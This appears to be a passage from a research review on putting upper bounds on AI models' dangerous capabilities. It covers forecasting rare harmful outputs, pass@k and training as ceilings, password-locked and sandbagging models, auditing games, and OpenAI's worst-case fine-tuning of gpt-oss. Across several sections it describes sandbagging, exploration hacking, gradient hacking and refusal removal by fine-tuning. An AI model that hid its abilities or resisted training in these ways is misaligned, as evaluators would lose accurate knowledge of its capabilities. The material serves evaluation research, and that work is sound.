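Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They forecast the worst of n queries by extending the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed.

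They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and the corresponding base models (the versions before any safety training). They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment, extrapolating as far as 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

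The forecasts of the highest p were too low 34% of the time, which is respectable for a forecast but means that a developer who used them as upper bounds would have been wrong in about a third of cases. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation, instead of the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled full responses, the forecasts did fairly well. When no test query worked more than half the time but some query in the larger set did, they predicted this in 75% of cases.

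Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when the sources differ. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail badly if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on the rare ones, no way of drawing the line will fix the forecast.

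They found the same bias when the behaviour was starting a response with an offensive word and the prompts were real ones that a filter had marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. To correct this bias, they fine-tune the model until its worst failures fall on the line. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but by a median factor of only 3.3 for one small model on the toxic prompts.

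When testing a claim that a model can't do something, evaluators can use this kind of forecasting to estimate what a great many attempts with one method would achieve, without making them all. Forecasting doesn't change the chance that the method misses an ability the model has.

### Many samples as a ceiling on reinforcement learning

A more ambitious proposal is that sampling a model enough times can bound what it will be able to do after further training. It comes from research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and training reinforces the correct ones. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

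Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with k as high as 1,024. Most were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems that it had not trained on are typical:

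| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model sets an upper limit on what current RLVR can achieve. If so, a developer could sample a model a thousand times per problem and treat the result as a ceiling on what an attacker would gain from this kind of training.

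If a model never succeeds at a problem, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal argument that no algorithm of this family can then make progress. But the argument requires a model that never succeeds, and 1,024 failures on a problem show only that the success rate is probably below 0.3%. A training run can easily make more attempts than the test included, so it may produce a success that the test missed.

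Later work has found the same pattern, though always with exceptions. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some questions gain a verified solution after RLVR, but more lose one. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an experiment on a newer Qwen model that cost about three dollars, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem in thirty. Even in Yue and colleagues' own data, the trained model solved 20 problems from a sample of programming problems, including one that the original never solved. Exceptions like these hardly affect a claim about what RLVR usually does, but they matter for a claim about a ceiling, which allows none.

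Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, reported a much larger exception. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it before, and chose a family of puzzles on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0% at pass@128. Ordinary RLVR failed, as the sceptics would predict. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, until the model very occasionally produced a full solution, and switched back to rewarding only full solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly. The final model solved the whole family, so an upper bound based on the original 128 samples would have been wrong by 100 percentage points.

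Other replies concern combinations of skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply them in sequence. It learned combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than any in training. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result in an artificial setting where the experimenters knew everything the model had trained on. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more samples. *Select and Improve* (2026) partly conflicts with these findings. Its models progressed from two-part combinations to combinations of three to five parts, but only if they had already seen some two-part examples. Without those, reinforcement learning achieved nothing,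 although the models had the separate skills.

The evidence from agents is weaker. *KARL* (2026) reports that 37.2% of the prompts a model had failed in all 16 attempts became at least partly solvable after reinforcement learning. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%, so the original model may already have been able to solve many of these prompts.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible way to reconcile these findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the original training had barely covered the task and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics and programming tests don't meet the first condition, since models have trained on a great deal of both. This makes pass@k an unreliable ceiling on dangerous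 abilities, because it has failed for the sort of rare skill that the training data barely cover and for which partial progress can be scored.

The ceiling also doesn't apply to other kinds of training. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than the original at every k, and an attacker with access to a stronger model could train a model this way. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports problems that a model sometimes solves but that reinforcement learning fails to teach it, so a high pass@k doesn't guarantee that training will help.

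### Lucky guesses

In mathematics, pass@k can also count lucky guesses as successes, because usually only the final answer is checked. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. The same trend appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

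*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that a base model gave many correct answers with flawed reasoning, and proposed counting a correct answer as a success only if another language model approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that this check changes almost nothing on newer models, so it seems to matter less now.

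Guesses inflate the original model's score, so a ceiling based on that score is too high and therefore safer. Applying the result to tasks where guessing doesn't work is risky. If some of the original model's success in mathematics is luck, reinforcement learning may be adding more real skill than the comparison suggests, and the trained model could then exceed the supposed ceiling on a task such as writing a working exploit.

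*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* also found that allowing longer answers raised pass@64 by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who had taken 64 samples per problem at the shorter length and concluded that the model couldn't solve the remaining problems would have mistaken the effect of the token limit for a limit on the model's ability.

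## Training on the dangerous task as a ceiling

Evaluators who suspect that their prompts have missed an ability can train the model on the dangerous task itself and test it again. If the trained model still fails, they can argue that the original could not have succeeded either, because training adds skill to whatever a model already has. Let P₀ be the score that the original model would reach at its best, and P₁ the score after training. The argument is then

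P₀ ≤ P₁ and P₁ < s, so P₀ < s

Evaluators can measure P₁. They have to argue for P₀ ≤ P₁, because they don't know P₀.

Training may also teach the model something new, which makes P₁ higher than P₀. The ceiling is then still valid, but looser than necessary, so the difference between eliciting and teaching, which Donoway and colleagues measure in bits, affects only how tight the ceiling is. Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, considers a loose ceiling a drawback because people who weigh the risks of a release need to know that a reported danger is real. He recommends running the test on a copy and releasing the version without the extra training.

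By 2023 the argument had a fairly strong form. If the training and test questions are random samples from one pool, and every training question comes with a correct answer, a capable model can keep failing only by interfering with the training process, which would probably take superhuman skill. Clymer, in his analysis for Redwood Research, worries about "more boring failures" too, and breaks the argument into separate claims. With one addition for human attackers, they come to four premises:

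1. The training signal penalises failure, so a model loses by doing worse than it could.
2. The optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) finds the abilities that are present.
3. The training examples cover the tested tasks.
4. Nobody else will train the model better.

The first three support a claim about what the model might do by itself, but a claim that covers people who can train the model also needs the fourth.

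### Models that are better than their teachers

Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for departing from its examples, which amounts to penalising failure only if the examples are good. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* describes what such training guarantees as a minimum of two levels:

P₁ ≥ min(quality of the examples, the model's ability to imitate them)

Suppose evaluators train a model on a chess grandmaster's moves. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, it was probably below that level before training. But if it now plays like a grandmaster, it may have been better than one before training. Setting a ceiling at a given standard therefore requires examples at least that good. Human experts can write expert-level examples, and slightly better ones too, because, as Clymer observes, a person can spend a week on an action that an AI agent produces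 in five minutes. But nobody can write examples of a skill beyond any human's.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, measured how much the quality of the examples matters. A password-locked model performs badly unless a set phrase appears in the prompt. The experimenters can estimate P₀ by including the phrase, then see how much of it training recovers without the phrase. They used models of about 7 billion parameters and four main tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), competition mathematics (12,500), explaining the fault in a piece of code (3,726) and multiple-choice questions on many subjects (15,439). They used 30% of each collection to try to restore the ability and another 20% to test the result.

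Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model outperformed that model but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they were given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and hacking skills by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 was much better than its predecessor, the results could have understated its abilities.

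Good examples weren't always enough either. When the task was to explain faults in code, training on reference explanations never restored the locked model's full performance, probably because it could not imitate them well. When the examples matched the model's own way of answering, it came very close to full performance on every task. In practice, evaluators don't know how a model answers at its best.

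A model that can't imitate a human hacker may still be able to hack. It might break the job into different steps than a human would, or reason about it at far greater length than anyone would write down. AI agents on RE-Bench show a mild version of this, since they check their scores much more often than people do. If a model fails after training on human examples, that is mainly evidence that it can't do the task the way humans do.

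Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, because the model finds its own strategy and evaluators only have to recognise success. A program can sometimes do this, for example by confirming that an exploit works. When people grade the results, the first premise can fail again, because the model may be better than they can recognise, and training may teach it to take advantage of their mistakes. Clymer gives the example of working out who runs an anonymous account from its writing style, a skill that humans might neither demonstrate nor think to look for.

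### How many examples it takes

Examples of dangerous work are expensive, and a developer may be able to afford only a few, but a few were usually enough for the locked models. On tasks with long answers, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a choice among four options carries at most two bits of information.

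Hofstätter and colleagues, in *The Elicitation Game*, compared several techniques on password-locked models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. They also found that methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best. Outside the laboratory, safety training can similarly make a model refuse dangerous requests across many different prompts, yet Roger notes that fine-tuning on about ten examples is enough to stop the refusals. In both cases, fine-tuning has to change only what the model attempts, which is much simpler than teaching it how to do the task.

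These results answer the objection about scarce examples for a model that underperforms across all tasks, but they are less reassuring for one that rarely underperforms. If a model underperforms on one training task in 1,000, correcting this can raise its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training may well not correct it. Clymer thinks this could matter when success on any one of a large number of tasks would be dangerous.

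A second objection concerns abilities that a model gains within a long context. Suppose an agent works on a project for a month and learns from its notes. It may have developed the ability to learn over a month from training on much shorter tasks, without any training on month-long ones. Clymer worries most about models with a recurrent internal state, a kind of running memory, because the usual training algorithms work badly over very long sequences. Such a model might be able to learn for a month even if developers had no practical way to train it to demonstrate that ability. Evaluators can run longer tests, but a month-long trial produces only one data point a month, which is far too few to train on. For tasks of this length, the second premise is weak even if the model is trying its best.

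The remaining objection is that a model might interfere with its own training, which is known as gradient hacking. It would have to shape its internal activity so that no small change to its weights improved its score on the training examples. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* looks for evidence in research on tamper resistance, where developers try to make a model's safety properties survive further training. In one method it discusses, developers adjust the weights directly, with full control of the data and the optimiser, but several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning still undo the effect. A model that can influence only its own activity and outputs has fewer tools than those developers, so resisting training should be harder for it.

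This argument seems good for current models and supervised fine-tuning, although research on tamper resistance is young, and a better method would weaken the comparison. It also suggests that evaluators shouldn't stop training too early, because they might see no improvement in a tamper-resistant model after a few dozen steps and mistake this for a ceiling.

### What reinforcement learning can miss or lose

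If nobody can write good examples, evaluators have to rely on reinforcement learning, and the second premise becomes much harder to defend. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several algorithms on the locked models. In the simplest, the model attempted 640 problems and the experimenters trained it on the best 64 answers, repeating this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faults. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model gave almost no correct answers at the start. A model whose answers were random tokens never improved.

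A model could take advantage of this need for early successes by never trying the approach that works, which researchers call exploration hacking. Suppose it knows of an unpublished flaw in an operating system, and evaluators train it to break into machines that run that system. If it never uses the flaw, training has nothing to reinforce, and it scores like a model that doesn't know about the flaw. According to *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, this is easiest when the model already knows the successful action and that action looks nothing like the unsuccessful ones. It is harder when near misses earn partial credit, because rewarding them can also make the full solution more likely. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models to resist reinforcement learning. Some of these models kept their low scores under reinforcement learning but recovered under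 supervised fine-tuning.

The usual remedy is to combine training on examples with reinforcement learning. Even mediocre examples may get a model to its first few successes, which reinforcement learning can then build on. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this combination often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The combination doesn't help much if no human or weaker model would include the successful approach in an example, as with the unpublished flaw.

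Reinforcement learning can also make P₁ lower than P₀ in a model that isn't resisting. On one mathematics benchmark, Yue and colleagues found that an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training can destroy an ability. A common algorithm samples a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, the chance that a group contains no success is

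0.998^8 ≈ 98.4%

Those groups provide almost no direct signal about the problem. Training on easier problems also makes the model more confident in its usual approaches, and a rare successful approach may disappear before the algorithm has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. With unlimited samples this wouldn't happen, because the exact solution to the training problem makes every correct answer more likely. Zhou's account is idealised, but it matched an experiment with 3,000 prompts, in which the problems the model could no longer solve after ordinary training were mainly those the original model rarely solved.

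Such losses can build up after the headline score has levelled off. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the share of test problems it solved in one attempt went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before.

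An evaluator who tested only the final version with 256 attempts would have put the ceiling nearly five points below what an earlier version could do. Evaluators can easily avoid this mistake by testing the original and several intermediate versions with the same number of attempts and taking the highest score. They can also choose the training problems more carefully. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had not yet solved, it beat the original at 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on hard problems can help a model solve problems it couldn't before, but also make it forget easier ones, so the earlier versions are still worth keeping.

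Supervised fine-tuning can also have this problem. A reasoning model has often developed its own style of reasoning, and training on another model's examples could disrupt it.

### The sandbagging auditing game

The researchers in the experiments on locked models knew which models were hiding something, but the evaluators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had to find out. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, and Oak only on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent uses computer tools to find a hidden piece of text. The other three did not hide any ability, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using simple detectors on the models' internal activity.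 It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models on up to sixteen examples per test from a stronger model.

| Model | Hid some ability? | Evaluators' probability of sandbagging, before training | After training | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% | Right |
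| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

The rules required a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model, so the evaluators probably chose some of these figures tactically. Without training, they classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was safe to deploy. With training, they classified two correctly.

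This poor result is only weak evidence against training as a ceiling, because the evaluators were attempting something harder. Training on a single correct example from the test in question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. On every test where the evaluators trained Cedar this way, it scored above the level its password unlocked. They ran out of time to train Oak on the capture-the-flag puzzles, but when Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

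Training also improved some of the honest models, so a large gain didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves in the example. Oak's gain overstated its hidden ability, since its password raised its score by only 13 points. Such overestimates are a problem for detecting sandbagging, which requires separating hidden ability from ordinary improvement, but they are safe for a ceiling, which only has to be no lower than the model's true ability. The evaluators also made overestimates more likely by picking the point in each training run where the model did best on the test.

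### Examples that miss the important task

The third premise failed for Oak, which sandbagged narrowly. The evaluators had trained it on other tests, where it was not hiding anything, and had seen no improvement on the puzzles. They mistook this for evidence of honesty and lowered their probability that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. Training on other tasks did help with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly. An example from the science questions raised its score by 17 points on the puzzles and by 41 on tic-tac-toe. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore the performance of either. Earlier researchers had more success with that technique, but Taylor and colleagues note that those researchers often used training data much closer to the test.

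Greenblatt and colleagues had reported more encouraging results. When they locked a model on both programming and mathematics, training on programming examples alone raised its mathematics score to about 28%, compared with 30% after training on mathematics itself. This largely worked even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject where the model had no hidden ability was not very effective, which fits what happened with Oak. Training can correct underperformance only if it occurs somewhere in the training data, and the correction may then spread.

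Evaluators can use this if they choose the training tasks at random from everything they want to test, and the model can't predict the choice. In Roger's counterexample, a model that guesses evaluators have good examples for programming but none for mathematics can underperform only in mathematics, and training it on programming won't change that. With only a few tasks, random choice may also leave out the most important one, as in Clymer's collusion example.

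The examples can differ from the test even when the task is the same. A language model can often distinguish its own text from someone else's, because someone else's text can contain words the model would have been unlikely to choose. During supervised fine-tuning the model trains on somebody else's solutions, while during the test it works from its own, so it could in principle perform well in training and keep underperforming on the test. Clymer passes on Roger's suggestion to build the examples by replacing irregular stretches of the model's own text with human writing, so that the model can't predict whose words come next. Clymer also suggests watching for a growing gap between how well a model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

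The third premise is strongest for tasks with clear answers, where evaluators can train on a random sample and test on the rest. It is weak for open-ended work such as steering a research project, where there may be no agreed example of a good answer. Evaluators then have to hope that training on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't, and Oak is a counterexample.

### Whether somebody else could train it better

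Roger thinks it is easy to stop a model from underperforming if its abilities are below human level, and perhaps if they are near it. To find the most that people could achieve with a model, evaluators have to build the best tools, write the best prompts and run the best training themselves, which he considers hard even for weak models. Restoring a password-locked model with a single example is not evidence that they have done this.

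Training methods have also kept improving on problems where the standard method had failed. Sun and colleagues' puzzle model, described earlier, went from never succeeding to solving a whole family of puzzles once it received partial credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead selects problems near the edge of what the model can do, adds a little guidance from a teacher so that some attempts succeed, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new approach reliable. This extended what the model could solve given many attempts. If an evaluator had trained the same model in the standard way and reported the result as a ceiling, newer training methods would have exceeded it within about a year, even though the evaluator had made no mistake by the standards of the time.

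Developers can allow for some of this with a safety margin, by treating a model as dangerous when the trained version comes within some distance of the threshold. The margin should cover modest improvements, but it would not have covered the puzzle model.

The fourth premise is therefore defensible when limited to a stated budget and date, though it is false as a claim about all future training. Within those limits, the developer can compare its own team with the attackers it has in mind, as in Clymer's contractor example, but it has to assume that those attackers have read the recipes above.

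### What locked models leave out

The evidence that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities comes mostly from models that researchers deliberately trained to hide them. These "locked" models may be easier to restore than a model whose underperformance arose naturally, and Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons. A locked model may follow one simple rule about when to perform well, whereas natural underperformance could depend on context in much more complicated ways. Locked models still produced some useful attempts for reinforcement learning to build on, and a naturally underperforming model might produce none. The researchers had also specifically trained the strong skill into the locked models, so it was probably easy to elicit.

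Roger worries most about a version of this last point. The locked models had been trained on correct answers to the kind of problem they later appeared unable to solve. But a model might work out a new hacking technique by general reasoning, with no example of it in its training data. He suggests training a model that is good at both mathematics and Welsh to be bad at mathematics in Welsh, then seeing whether fine-tuning restores the ability.

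A model that sandbags deliberately might also reason about its situation and adapt to the evaluators' training, for instance by performing well whenever it believes it is being trained. Evaluators might catch such a model if they can read its reasoning. The models in the auditing game, by contrast, had a fixed habit of underperforming, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that these models had any robust conception of themselves as doing so.

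Greenblatt and colleagues measured part of the difference by training very small models (18 million parameters) on a toy task and comparing those locked from the start of training with those locked only afterwards. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to recover to the same extent. That is a modest increase when the starting point is a handful of examples, though a toy task is weak evidence. Clymer adds a theoretical reason for optimism. If a model underperforms because of a removable piece of reasoning, the optimiser should remove it however it got there. He would want this confirmed on several kinds of underperforming model.

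The number of such models is small. Suppose we treat the two sandbaggers in the auditing game as random draws from all the sandbagging models we might meet. Two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that misses up to

1 − √0.05 ≈ 78%

of them. With a 78% chance of a miss, a failed test would lower a 10% probability that the model is capable only to about 8%. To bring the upper bound on misses down to the 9% that a final probability of 1% required, evaluators would need 32 restorations in a row with no failure. The many locked models in other experiments help, but they are so alike that they count for much less than the same number of independent cases. The theoretical argument therefore has to carry a good deal of the weight.

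More models of this kind would still leave out the abilities that matter most for a ceiling. Experimenters test whether training recovers an ability by comparing the trained model's score with its true level, which they know only because a password, or something like it, has already revealed it. If nobody has ever seen a model do something, experimenters have no known level to compare with, so they can't distinguish a failure to recover the ability from its absence. Clymer gives the example of learning over long periods. If a model hid this skill and nobody could unlock it, nobody could build a test to show that training had failed to recover it.

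Abilities that people discovered late, such as GPT-4 Turbo's skill at exploiting buffer overflows, could partly solve this problem. Researchers could train the old model with the methods of its day and check whether that training would have predicted what Naptime later achieved. Greenblatt and colleagues used locked models because they knew of only a few natural failures of this kind. Even a long list of such failures would include only abilities that somebody eventually found.

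## Trained ceilings in open-weight releases and filtered models

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, so tests of the released version are a poor guide to the worst that people could do with it. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

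OpenAI researchers wanted to find out how close a malicious user could bring gpt-oss to the company's "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats.

### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect expert data and can spend at least $1 million on computing power, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, rewarding it for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it practice questions from public and internal collections. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a terminal, standard security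 tools and a browser that blocked pages containing solutions.

The biology model was tested on four main sets of questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives further expert scores for some of these sets.

| Biology test | Task | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
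| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about know-how that is rarely written down | 63% or 80%, depending on the baseline | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% or 54%, depending on the baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below |

Much of the improvement in biology came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing. The released model scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer them. The trained model practised on procedures into which o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model, had inserted errors, but it still fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA. The inserted errors may not have covered the mistakes that people make in real laboratories.

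Training barely improved the hacking scores. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores, and the trained model didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts. On professional-level challenges it scored 3 percentage points below o3. On five simulated networks that an agent had to break into, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions and a scaffold in which gpt-oss chose the best of several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points.

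The professional-level score allows 12 attempts at each challenge. Wallace and colleagues extended the curve and estimated that solving 75% of the challenges would take about 367 attempts at each. They think needing that many attempts could deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be practical for one searching open-source code offline. An attacker with a million-dollar budget could surely afford 367 attempts, so the score after 12 is not a ceiling for them.

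### The comparison with o3

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the trained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues describe that decision as a broad judgement to which their scores were one input. The part of it that rests on o3 can be set out as three claims:

1. No attacker within the budget will get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.
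2. The trained gpt-oss is no better than o3 at anything that would make a model High.
3. A model that performs as o3 did is below High.

The claim about attackers depends on the premises of the training argument, especially that nobody else will train the model better. OpenAI had an advantage, since few attackers have comparable methods or staff. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. In the model card, OpenAI calls its professional-level hacking scores likely lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially, so it is hard to see how the same scores could be a ceiling.

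The evidence is mixed on whether o3 is at least as good as the trained gpt-oss on every test. Wallace and colleagues report that the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and lost on the other biology tests. The model card, which covers a slightly later version, shows o3 ahead on all of them. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the trained model did about as well as o3 on average. Some of the confidence intervals are several points wide, so small leads by either model mean little.

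A model that is weaker on average can still be stronger at the one task that matters. OpenAI observed this among open-weight models, none of which consistently beat the others on biology. The comparison between gpt-oss and o3 is more reliable than most, because OpenAI trained both to reason with similar techniques, and o3 can also interpret images, which gpt-oss can't. Wallace and colleagues gave o3 no extra training on the dangerous tasks, and such training would probably have increased its lead.

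The argument can hold even if o3 was capable of more than OpenAI's tests showed. Suppose High begins at 60 on some scale, OpenAI measured o3 at 50, and better methods would have brought o3 to 65. OpenAI would then have been wrong to call o3 safe. But if the trained gpt-oss scored 48 and can't do better, it is still below 60. The argument requires only that a score of 50 is too low to count as High. If gpt-oss also has 15 points of hidden ability, however, it can reach 63, and the comparison would not have revealed this.

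The margin was probably small. In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes o3 as close to the threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA.

### What outside reviewers could check

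Because the training took so many resources, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of repeating the work. METR made 17 recommendations, limited to changes OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance and added training data that resembled the test more closely. Both changes mattered because ProtocolQA was the test o3 had not passed.

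METR's main remaining criticism is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasoning for them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't check the claim that o3's performance is below High. On Tacit Knowledge, for example, both o3 and the trained gpt-oss scored above the 63% baseline and below the 80% one, and a reader can't tell which baseline counts. METR did its review under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

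METR also notes that its review left out people with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker. A biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. An attacker could then start from a much better model without paying for the improvement, so a budget for each attacker doesn't limit the total training the model receives.

OpenAI later applied the same worst-case estimate to gpt-oss-safeguard, two models it fine-tuned from gpt-oss without adding biology or hacking data. This is reasonable if the original ceiling was sound, because an attacker's retraining of either model amounts to a second round of fine-tuning on gpt-oss. Any error in the original estimate would also affect the estimate for the new models.

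Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and concluded that it would add little to the risk. They didn't retrain those models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But showing that a model adds little risk doesn't put a ceiling on what it can do, and they warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High.

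### Leaving facts out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning something by filtering its training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Perhaps the remaining half still contained most of the same facts.

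O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered more aggressively. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only what they removed from the data. To build the filters, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Another version used a small classifier to review some of these documents and kept the ones it classified as harmless. This version added less than 1% to the computation.

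O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, against 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects were not noticeably lower.

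O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add to a finished model had usually failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly weakened some of those safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models.

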